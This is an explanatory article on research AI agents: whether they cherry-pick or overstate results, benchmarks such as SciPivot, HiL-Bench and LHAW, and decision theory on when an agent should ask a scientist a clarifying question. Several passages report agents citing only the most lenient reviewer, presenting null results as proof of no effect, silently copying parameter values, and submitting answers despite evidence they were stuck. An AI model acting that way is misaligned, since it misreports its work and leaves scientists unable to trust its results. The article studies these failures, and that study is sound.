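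These studies found less evidence of cherry-picking than one might expect. The agents started with marketable claims but withdrew them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people who answered a survey by Kirgis and colleagues had predicted that they would cherry-pick results or adjust the analysis until something looked significant. In the alphaXiv experiment, only 22.6% of studies reported support for their main hypothesis. The nearest thing to favourable selection in the NeurIPS runs was that, when the automated reviewers disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

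### Overstated conclusions and high marks for rigour

Agents can overstate negative results too. In the alphaXiv experiment, 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results presented a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. A non-significant result means only that a study didn't detect an effect, perhaps because its sample was too small. A reader with some training in statistics could have spotted the mistake in the first draft by comparing the claim with the sample size.

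Running the code revealed more serious errors. A guest editor at the agents' journal turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Testing the major criticisms overturned the headline conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and testing the minor ones did so in 24 of 120.

These results are hard to reconcile with the experiment's most favourable one. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for how well the claims matched the evidence. Human papers scored slightly higher for novelty (by 0.39 points) and significance (by 0.30).

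The rigour scores are weak evidence about agents in general. The judges read only the text, and the same preprint reports that all 21 text-only judges it tested failed a basic check involving text with its words scrambled. The agents' overall lead also came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. This may mean that a good procedure can make agents' papers more rigorous, or at least make them look more rigorous to another model.

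The difference in originality was much larger in a separate comparison. Times Higher Education reports that 89% of human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Maier, who gives the human share as 90%, explains that the comparison covers only continual learning (training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones), not all 936 studies, as the Times Higher Education report seems to suggest. It set 125 agent studies against 166 papers that major conferences had accepted. Those conferences select for novelty, and the agents' studies had not been selected that way, so part of the gap comes from the choice of papers.

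Still, in most of the agents' studies, the agent diagnosed a problem in a test it had built itself and proposed no solution. Only 11% offered a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers. A supervisor could have seen this weakness in the research plan, before the agent ran anything.

### Can models recognise when to change course?

People would have less reason to watch agents if agents could spot the moments when their scientific judgement needs correcting. Sun and colleagues built the SciPivot benchmark to test whether they can. They drew on six months of records from 26 computational projects in which senior researchers supervised agents and reviewed the work several times a day. Each pivotal moment in the benchmark is a point where a researcher stepped in to correct the agent's scientific judgement. The benchmark includes a moment only if the records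 preserve the state of the project beforehand and link the correction to an identifiable error.

In one case, an agent was fitting a cloth simulation with six parameters. It had fixed four of them at zero in every earlier run, and its best fits for the other two were at the limits of the search range. The agent proposed a finer search of those two, but the researcher told it to fit all six. The agent had no evidence that the four parameters should be zero, but after repeating that choice in every run, it had come to treat it as a rule.

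The benchmark has 248 such cases. The tested model sees the project record up to the intervention and has to choose between the agent's original plan and the corrected one. Accuracy is the share of choices that match the correction, so guessing would score 50%. About half the cases involve planning errors, such as starting expensive runs before basic checks, and about half involve errors of focus, where the experiment doesn't address the research question. Many cases involve more than one kind of error.

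The first two columns give accuracy in percent at a medium reasoning setting, and the third gives the best result under any tested setting:

| | With project record | Plans only | Best with record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.5 | 63.7 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.9 | 58.9 | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.1 | 54.0 | 38.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.1 | 46.8 | 37.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.2 | 55.8 | 52.0 |
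| Researchers new to the project | 73.4 | – | – |

Every model did worse when it could read the project record, although for GPT-6 Astra the difference could be chance. The record contains the original agent's mistaken explanations along with the data, and models tend to rely on them. In the case with the broken scoring program, Claude Opus 5 initially accepted the note that had ruled out a fault. On its first review, it questioned the program and switched to the corrected plan, but it switched back on the second. Across all five models, the first review corrected 422 wrong answers and made 302 right ones wrong, while the second corrected 264 and made 305 wrong.

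These scores don't measure how often agents make bad decisions in general. Sun and colleagues kept mainly cases on which the models' answers varied, and they appear to have scored the models on those same answers. They did not use people's answers to choose cases, so the gap between people and models could be larger or smaller on ordinary decisions. The records also can't show what would have happened if the original plan had gone ahead.

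Sun and colleagues conclude that agents need better judgement so that people can intervene less often. A researcher who has to check a project several times a day can supervise only a few projects. They argue that adding rules doesn't solve this, because models follow long lists of instructions less reliably and an instruction to check a measurement doesn't identify which assumption is wrong. They suggest training models on the pairs of plans but have not yet tried it.

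That is a good goal for developers, but it gives laboratories no reason to reduce supervision yet. The 13 people in the comparison were PhD students and postdocs who had never seen the projects. With an agent to help them read the records, they chose the corrected plan more often than any model did. This suggests that a useful supervisor doesn't have to be the scientist who started the project.

### Which failures a question would have prevented

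Asking the scientist a question helps when they have information or authority that the agent lacks. For example, the scientist can decide whether a coarse approximation is good enough, or whether the agent may change code as well as settings. A short answer could have changed the fusion study and perhaps shortened the plateau in the architecture project. In the NeurIPS runs, the agents might have kept their ambitious ideas if they had asked whether a failed test on synthetic data was reason enough to drop them. Most of these questions arise only once work is under way, so even a perfect conversation at the start would not have covered them.

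Clarifying questions would not have helped with the answer key, the overwritten failures, the missing experimental condition or the rate-limit errors, because everyone would have agreed on what to do. The agent either didn't notice the problem or didn't treat it as one. Somebody had to open the code or the raw output. An agent can sometimes do this, as one did at the journal, but whoever does it has to look at more than the manuscript.

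Checking is less useful when the checker lacks the relevant knowledge. The narrow-peak setting produces working code and normal-looking output, so only a person or model that knows the biology will detect the problem. Checking also helps little when the agent doesn't act on the findings, as happened with the NeurIPS reviews and the architecture agent's notes. Those runs needed a model with better judgement or a person with the authority to stop them. Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues expect stronger models to remove many coding and execution errors, but they think original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on human researchers.

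## When is a question to the scientist worth its cost?

A question takes up a scientist's time and may hold up the run until the answer comes. When deciding whether to ask, the agent has to weigh these drawbacks against the probable benefit of an answer.

### The rule for acting or asking

Engineers worked out such a rule for software assistants long before language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut used the words in a message to estimate the probability p that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

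Horvitz compares these options by their expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. For acting, it is:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

Here u is the value of an outcome to the user. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form but use their own values of u. Acting is usually the best option if the user wants the service and the worst if they don't. A question is a small nuisance in both cases, so asking is usually the best option when p is between two thresholds. LookOut does nothing when p is below the lower threshold, asks when p is between the two, and acts when p is above the upper one.

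A scientist who has given an agent a task clearly wants something done, so the agent mainly has to choose between acting on its best guess and asking. Take the engineer whose request fits a flow simulation at Re = 20 or Re = 100. The agent thinks that Re = 100 is more likely, and p is the probability that it is right. Suppose the run is worth 100 if the assumption is right and −40 if it is wrong, because a misleading result wastes computing time and could lead to a bad design. A question costs 10, and the engineer always answers correctly. The expected values are:

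Acting: 100p − 40(1 − p) = 140p − 40

Asking: 100 − 10 = 90

The agent should ask when the expected value of acting without asking, 140p − 40, is less than the value of asking, 90. This is the case when p is below about 0.93. If the penalty for asking is 50, asking yields only 50 and the threshold falls to about 0.64.

| Probability that the assumption is right | Act | Ask, at a cost of 10 | Ask, at a cost of 50 |
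|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 58 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 86 | 90 | 50 |
| 0.95 | 93 | 90 | 50 |

With the cheaper question, even an agent that is 90% sure should ask. A wrong guess is 140 worse than a right one, so a 10% chance of guessing wrong costs 14 on average, which is more than the question. In general, if a right run is worth W, a wrong one L, and the question costs c, the agent should ask when:

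p < 1 − c/(W − L)

The same question can be much more disruptive at one time than at another. Horvitz points out that unwanted help is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, and LookOut waited longer before offering help with long messages because users needed time to read them. It also let users set the two thresholds themselves, so they didn't have to assign a number to every outcome. A scientist could set the thresholds for a research agent in the same way.

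### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from acting with it rather than without it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* showed how to assign a number to removing or reducing any uncertainty. In the cylinder example, the answer raises the expected value from 140p − 40 to 100, so it is worth 140(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the answer is worth 14, and subtracting the question's cost of 10 leaves a net gain of 4.

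In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turned this calculation into a procedure for language-model agents. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer is and works out the value of the best action it could take after updating its probabilities on that answer. The question's value is the average of these values, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the value of acting now. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds its cost, then repeats the calculation, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

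A simpler design has the agent ask until its confidence passes a fixed level, such as 90%, but the right level depends on the stakes. Dong and colleagues tested their agent on two guessing games, one worth 1 point for a correct animal and the other worth 10 points for a correct medical diagnosis. Both games deducted 0.05 points per question. Their agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after an agent with a fixed threshold had stopped. The formula for the cylinder example shows why. If a wrong guess is worth nothing and one question would settle the answer, the agent should ask about the animal when p is below 0.95 and about the diagnosis when p is below 0.995.

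With Gemini 2.5 Flash playing both games, the procedure beat the best simpler design by 1.36 points when the penalty per question was 0.05, even though the researchers had tuned the simpler designs separately for each penalty. At a penalty of 0.10, however, the procedure scored 1.38 against 2.28 for the best alternative. At 0.20, the procedure scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0.

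The rule itself can't explain the last result, because an agent with accurate probabilities that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost shouldn't do worse, on average, than one that acts immediately. Unless the loss was due to chance, the model must have overestimated the gain from its questions. Dong and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities matched their accuracy reasonably well for animals but less well for diagnoses.

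Poor estimates are probably a bigger problem in research, where the agent may not have a list of 15 possible answers. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, agents often gave no sign of noticing that a vague question was missing anything. Such an agent in effect sets p at 1, so no clarifying question seems worth asking, however little of the scientist's time it would take.

### Wrong answers and reversible work

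The cylinder example assumes what the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, calls perfect information, meaning that the expert is always correct. A real engineer may misremember. If the answer is right with probability r and the agent follows it, asking yields 140r − 40 − c, so the agent should ask when:

p < r − c/140

With answers that are right 95% of the time and a question that costs 10, the threshold falls from 0.93 to about 0.88.

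Less reliable answers can be worth nothing, because an answer has value only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the agent is 90% sure of Re = 100, and the engineer's answers are right 80% of the time. If the engineer says Re = 20, the probability of Re = 100 falls only to about 69%. The agent should still run the study at Re = 100, just as it would if the engineer had said Re = 100.

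When the agent can undo its work, a wrong guess does less harm. Horvitz shows that the less harm an unwanted action does, the lower the probability at which the software should act. Suppose the engineer would spot the wrong Reynolds number immediately, and repeating the run would reduce the value by 20. A wrong guess then ends with a value of 80 instead of −40, and the agent should ask only when p is below 0.5. Because the agent has already picked the likelier of two options, p is at least 0.5, and it should start without asking.

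This works only if somebody notices the mistake. Even if the simulation is easy to repeat, the engineer may not notice that a competent study addressed the wrong question. If the engineer has a 50% chance of spotting the mistake, a wrong guess is worth 20 on average, and the confidence threshold for guessing rises to about 88%. If a wrong guess would use up a rare sample, for a loss of 400, the agent should ask unless it is at least 98% sure.

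Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week. The cylinder agent could build the geometry, which is the same for both studies, and run the solver only once it has the Reynolds number.

Whether an agent has other work to do also affects when it should ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) is mainly about several agents competing for one person's attention, but it begins with a single agent that can either ask the person or search existing records for the answer. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the answer, a single search settles whether they do, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers in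 50% of cases. If the agent also has a step to complete that doesn't depend on the answer, and the person is available, it should ask at once and work on that step while it waits. Under this policy, the person answers in 75% of cases, but the total cost is lower than if the agent had searched first, because waiting for the answer no longer wastes time. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't judge an agent only by how rarely it asks. They assume, optimistically, that answers and successful searches are always correct.

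### Why an answer loses value during the run

So far, the agent has had to decide before starting work. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, studied what happens when the answer comes later. In their commitment model, each action that depends on the missing fact commits the agent to its guess. If C(t) is the share of work committed by time t, then:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

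Suppose the agent is 70% sure that Re = 100. At the start, the answer is worth 140 × 0.3 = 42. Once half the work depends on the guess, the answer is worth at most 21. Once more than about 76% of the work depends on it, the answer is worth less than the question's cost of 10, so it is too late to ask.

The paper's exact definition of C(t) counts only the actions taken so far, so if the first action depends on the goal, C(t) is already 1 and the answer would be worthless from then on. The argument makes more sense if C(t) is a share of the whole run, as in the cylinder calculation. The model also assumes that the agent can't undo committed actions, though in software it often can.

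Gulati and colleagues expected different kinds of information to lose value at different rates. An answer about the goal should lose value quickly because the goal affects nearly everything that follows. An answer about an input, such as which file holds the data, should lose value more gradually because only some steps use the file and the agent may find it on its own. An agent may not notice a missing constraint (a rule or limit on the work) until it has broken it, and fixing the work afterwards can be difficult.

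### An experiment with answers at fixed times

To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues took 84 task variants with information deliberately removed. They came from three benchmarks:

- MCP-Atlas has 36 tasks in which the agent uses software tools, usually in 6 to 20 actions.
- TheAgentCompany has 30 office tasks on a simulated company network.
- SWE-Bench Pro has 18 tasks in which the agent repairs code, some of them needing more than 100 actions.

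The agents could not ask questions. Instead, the researchers inserted the missing information as a user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after the agent had taken 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the actions the model normally needed with full instructions. In two other conditions, the agent either had the full instructions from the start or never received the missing information. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash worked on all three benchmarks, and DeepSeek V3.2 only on MCP-Atlas. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times under each condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

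The success measure, pass@3, is the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. The results for the two more informative benchmarks were:

| Missing information | Full from start | Never | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas: goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas: input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
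| MCP-Atlas: constraint | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The goal results on MCP-Atlas fit the commitment model well. Full information raised success from 0.40 to 0.80, and an answer at 10% of the run achieved almost all of that gain. An answer at 30% raised success only to 0.50, about a quarter of the gain, and an answer at 70% brought no improvement. In one task, the user wanted spreadsheet-ready data, but the agents chose JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs, instead of CSV. By the halfway point, two of three models had built their work around JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had finished in the wrong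 format.

These runs are so short that the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In a six-action task, the 10% and 30% messages both arrive after the first action. The practical advice is therefore to settle the goal almost immediately, and not to treat the exact percentages as a timetable for longer work.

Gulati and colleagues conclude that answers about inputs keep their value until about halfway through the run. The MCP-Atlas results provide little support for this. When the answer came halfway through, success was 0.36, compared with 0.33 when it never came, a difference of about one success across 28 task-model pairs. The answer had by then lost nearly 90% of its possible benefit, about as much as an answer about the goal. The SWE-Bench Pro results fit the claim better, since an answer halfway through still raised success from 0.63 to 0.79.

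On SWE-Bench Pro, answers about constraints became gradually less useful the later they came. The constraint results on MCP-Atlas don't show whether timing matters, because agents with full information did no better than agents without it. The results on TheAgentCompany don't show this either, because even with full information agents succeeded in at most 29% of cases, and never on the constraint tasks.

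### Are late answers worse than none?

On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about constraints still helped, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any kind of clarification after the middle of the run makes performance worse than never asking. Agents that received the constraint at 70% of the run succeeded in 74% of cases, and those that received it at 90% succeeded in 68%, compared with 56% for agents that never received it. Late answers about goals and inputs also helped on this benchmark. The paper's own discussion reports that late constraint answers stayed above the baseline.

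The clearest case of apparent harm is input information on MCP-Atlas, where success was 0.25 with an answer at 90% and 0.33 with no answer. The difference is about two of the 28 pairs and could easily be chance. A late answer can still damage an individual run. Agents that learned halfway through a budget report that all figures had to be in thousands tried to rescale what they had already written and sometimes introduced rounding errors. But the overall results don't show that this is typical.

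These results don't firmly establish the benefit of late answers either. Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks took only one action with full information, so all five messages arrived after the first action, and the "90%" answer wasn't really late. The samples were small, with 12 to 31 task-model pairs for each kind of information. In significance tests that separated the tasks by kind of information and by how much its absence mattered, no answer after 30% of the run produced a reliable improvement.

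Late answers increased wasted work. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the answer came 10% of the way through a task, agents had already taken an average of 0.7 actions that a fully informed agent would not have taken. When it came 90% of the way through, they had taken 10.4. Some of these actions may have been useful exploration, so the true waste is probably lower. Even so, a late answer can lead to a successful result while wasting much more work than an early one.

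### When models chose the moment themselves

In a separate study, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. Each model worked through 100 sessions on seven incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany, with a simulated user who supplied the missing information on request. The researchers warned the models that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average time of first question | Successful sessions |
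|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the run | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the run | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | Not reported |

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier". That label is hard to justify, since every task lacked something and the model was instructed to ask. If anything, all three models asked too rarely, although in some tasks what was missing may have been harmless.

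The timing is more worrying, because a goal question almost halfway through is late judged by the MCP-Atlas results. But the paper estimates that the window for input questions lasts until about the middle of the run, and GPT-5.2's average fell inside it, so the abstract's claim that no model asked within the best window for the missing information is too strong. The sessions also used office tasks, where the timing of goal answers had made no reliable difference.

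Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 while asking fewer questions, perhaps because it asked better ones. The paper's examples don't support this explanation, though, since they describe GPT-5.2's questions as specific and Claude's as broad. The models also differ in many other ways, so we can't infer much from these success rates about how much an agent should ask. Agents may also behave differently in scientific work.

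### From office work to research

The experiments by Gulati and colleagues covered tool use, office work and coding but no complete scientific study, so applying their results to research is an inference. It seems reasonable to treat the Reynolds number like a goal, because it determines the solver, the time step and what the engineer can learn from the output. The agent should settle it before setting up the simulation. The location of a data file is more like an input, which the agent can look for while doing other work.

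The commitment model may fit laboratory experiments better than it fits code, because a chemist can't recover a sample the agent has already used in a reaction, while a programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An early question is therefore likely to be worth more in the laboratory, even if the scientist has to stop other work to answer it.

A late question may also have a benefit that these success rates don't measure. If the engineer learns after the run that the agent assumed Re = 20, the run is still useless for studying vibration, but the engineer knows not to base a design on it. In the worked example, this would avoid part of the loss of 40 even after all the computing time had been used.

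## Do current agents ask when they should?

An agent can decide whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that something is missing. The evidence so far is not encouraging. On SciConvBench, models told to look for gaps still failed most of the fluid mechanics cases with missing information. In the 300 office sessions of the timing study, even the model that asked most often asked in only about half. Neither experiment covered a whole research project.

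### Ninety-two questions and no answers

Emami and colleagues tested an agent on ten AstaBench tasks, each of which runs from an idea to a finished report. The agent used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and worked under three conditions:

| Condition | Questions over all ten tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No tool for asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with encouragement to seek feedback | 1 | 0.36 |
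| The same, plus an instruction to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The zero is uninformative because the agent had no way to ask. The single question in the second condition is more informative, because there the agent had a tool for asking and was encouraged to use it. When an important resource was unavailable, it still chose to make an assumption rather than ask.

Nobody answered the questions, so the scores can't show that asking them makes research worse. Each question received only AstaBench's automatic prompt to continue, so the agent in the third condition kept stopping and learned nothing. The drop to 0.24 may show the effect of pointless interruptions, but it can't show what effect a scientist's answers would have had. The drop from 0.39 to 0.36 came with one question across ten tasks and could easily be chance.

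In the third condition, agents used 71% of their questions to ask the person to assess the quality of the work, 25% to ask for guidance, such as a choice between options, and only 4% to ask for a correction. An agent that has to ask before every action will naturally often ask whether its work is all right.

The tasks came without a list of planted gaps, so we don't know how many questions a good agent would have asked. GPT-5-mini is also well behind current models. The stronger models covered in Ai2's *AstaBench update* (2026), including GPT-5.5, might behave differently if they had the same tool.

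### Copying from example files

An agent may also stay silent because it has found an answer elsewhere. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, studied this with GEOS, a program that simulates underground processes such as carbon dioxide storage. GEOS users have to write input files that specify the mesh, materials, equations and much else. The study used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

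The researchers took eight full descriptions of simulations and made two shorter versions of each. The milder versions left out 89 values in total, all of them software defaults or standard numerical settings. The harder ones left out 184, including 105 physical properties such as densities, viscosities and permeabilities. Both kept the information that defines the problem, such as geometry and applied loads. The agent could consult a "supervisor", another language model with access to the full description.

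The agent asked a question in two of 64 trials. In 32 trials, the instructions warned that each question takes up the researcher's time and told the agent to infer values when it could. In the other 32, they let it ask or infer, whichever was more reliable. The agent asked one question under each set of instructions, so the discouraging wording doesn't explain why it rarely asked.

Ho and colleagues think the agents took the missing values from example files that come with GEOS. The agents opened or searched these files 142 to 404 times per batch of eight tasks. The team checked 26 values missing from one of the harder descriptions and found 15 of them in other examples. A fluid viscosity of 0.001 Pa·s appeared in 210 files, and a permeability of 10⁻¹² m² in 51.

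Copying the viscosity is reasonable because the value is close to that of water. Copying the permeability is riskier because permeability varies enormously between rocks, and the value's use in 51 other simulations is weak evidence about the rock this scientist has in mind. If the agent doesn't report where the number came from, it has made a silent assumption.

For one version of the agent, the missing values reduced the similarity between its files and an expert's reference files from 0.92 with full descriptions to 0.83 with both the milder and the harder ones. The comparison may not be exact, because the 0.92 matches that agent's average over a larger set of 17 tasks. Access to the supervisor changed the scores by no more than about one percentage point, which is unsurprising because the agent hardly used it.

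The explanation is plausible but unproven, and Ho and colleagues ran each combination of task and setting only once. As a next step, they propose testing the explanation directly by hiding all the examples that resemble the task and seeing whether the agent starts asking.

If the answer is in a file the agent can read, a low number of questions may just mean that the agent is good at searching. A benchmark of asking therefore has to withhold information that the agent can't find or guess. Such a benchmark shows whether an agent can recognise a real gap, but not how often it will need to ask at work, because real laboratories are full of old input files that may contain the answer.

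### Counting missed and unnecessary questions

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 150 software repairs and 150 database queries. Annotators at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, introduced three to five information gaps into each task. One query, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". The team rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or by searching the files, and kept only tasks that the reference models solved at most 5% of the time without asking.

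Most of the gaps become visible only after work begins. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

The agent sends its questions to a language model that has a list of the gaps. If a question targets one of them, the model returns the answer, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The benchmark then calculates:

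Precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions

Recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 falls when an agent asks unnecessary questions, which lower precision, or misses necessary ones, which lowers recall. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each uncover a different gap. Its recall is 80% but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

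Each cell below gives the percentage for database queries, then for software. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 / 67.3 | 5.3 / 2.0 | 14.0 / 23.5 | 55.3 / 56.5 | 22.3 / 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 / 67.3 | 17.3 / 1.3 | 22.7 / 27.0 | 54.3 / 52.3 | 32.1 / 35.6 |
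| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 / 84.7 | 35.3 / 5.3 | 59.2 / 36.2 | 35.6 / 47.5 | 44.5 / 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 / 69.1 | 39.3 / 9.4 | 61.2 / 34.6 | 54.3 / 26.3 | 57.5 / 29.9 |

All four models could do most of the tasks when they had the information they needed. The GPT models missed most of the gaps, while Gemini found more of them in the databases but wasted nearly two thirds of its questions there. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models ask too little about software because they fall back on their extensive knowledge of ordinary programming practice. If so, agents could be most likely to guess instead of asking in the fields they know best.

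Some agents had evidence that they should ask but went ahead without asking. GPT-5.4 had to find places with "stable economic conditions", and it wrote a query using the relevant column even though the documentation stated that the column did not exist in the database. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes concluded that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, much as the architecture agent noted that it needed a new direction and then carried on.

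The scoring is harsh in places. A sensible but broad question counts as irrelevant, though a human colleague would probably have asked what the agent meant, and a question that covers two gaps gets credit for only one. Ask-F1 also weights every gap equally, which is fair here because each one blocks the task, but wouldn't be fair in a study where some choices hardly matter.

Ask-F1 also doesn't predict success very well, because an agent that asks about four of five gaps still fails the task. On the benchmark's public page, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved about 20% of all tasks, although their Ask-F1 scores were 30% and 43%.

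Newer models do far better. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result on an earlier version of the public ranking, at 27.67%. Scale Labs has since listed scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. If the ranking still uses the share of tasks solved, the leading agents now resolve every planted gap in most tasks. The results in the table are therefore better evidence of how agents fail than of how often the latest ones fail.

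### When fewer questions are enough

HiL-Bench relies on people to decide which gaps matter, whereas Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, used agents' results. They removed information from tasks in the three benchmarks that the timing study also used, then ran agents several times on each shortened task. They classed the missing information as critical if every run failed and as harmless if every run succeeded, since agents could work it out. Mixed results formed a third category. The final set has 285 shortened tasks.

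The researchers then gave the agents a simulated user to ask and measured how much success improved per question. They also had a language model judge whether each run with questions contained too many or too few. On the 100 tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, the results were:

| Model | Runs with a question | Tasks solved without / with asking | Percentage points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|
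| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% / 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% / 71% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% / 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% / 72% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% / 65% | 0.15 |

(For Gemini 3 Pro, another table in the paper implies 77% with asking.)

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 14 questions for each additional task it solved, while Claude asked about six. In runs where the models asked questions, the judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too many in 38% and too few in 21%, while Gemini 3 Flash asked too many in 8% and too few in 31%.

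On software repairs, GPT-5.2 was the only one of four models that asked often, although the previous result makes its questions look like a nuisance. It asked in 81% of runs and raised its success from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A laboratory can't assume that an agent that asks sensibly in one kind of work will do so in another.

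### Questions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how agents and people behave when the work is the user's own, which benchmarks can't show. It analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, which people overwhelmingly use for software. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

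Experienced users let Claude act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5%, where a turn is the work Claude does between the user's messages. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking every action in advance and step in when something goes wrong.

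| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
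| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agents' stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, although offering a choice of approaches can also clarify what the user wants. Users supplied context or corrections in 32% of their interruptions, which is concerning because a question from the agent might have made some of these unnecessary, though the data can't show how many.

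This agent asks questions much more often than the one in the GEOS study, and Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But the GEOS agent ran on a different model and had a simulated supervisor, whereas these users were at their keyboards. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the sessions. It acknowledges that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, so the higher rate of questions on harder tasks is a good sign but doesn't prove good judgement.

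### Telling the agent what a question costs

The cheapest remedy is a sentence in the instructions. Pu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks with different descriptions of the user and measured progress as the average share of each task's requirements that the agent met:

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in progress, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
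| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 added 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions added only 2.3. The agent was somewhat sensible about when to ask less. It asked about one question per run when the information was critical and the user was waiting, but only 0.22 per run when the information was harmless and the user was very busy.

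Instructions to ask are less useful when the agent doesn't notice that information is missing. GPT-5-mini asked one question despite being encouraged to ask, and neutral wording made no difference in the GEOS study. In those cases, something other than the agent's own judgment has to trigger the question.

### A separate check for missing information

One option is a detector outside the agent that compares the request with a list of what a complete task needs, such as the nine parts of a SciConvBench specification. It would mark each item as stated, available in the files, or missing, and pause the run until the scientist supplied the missing items or allowed a default.

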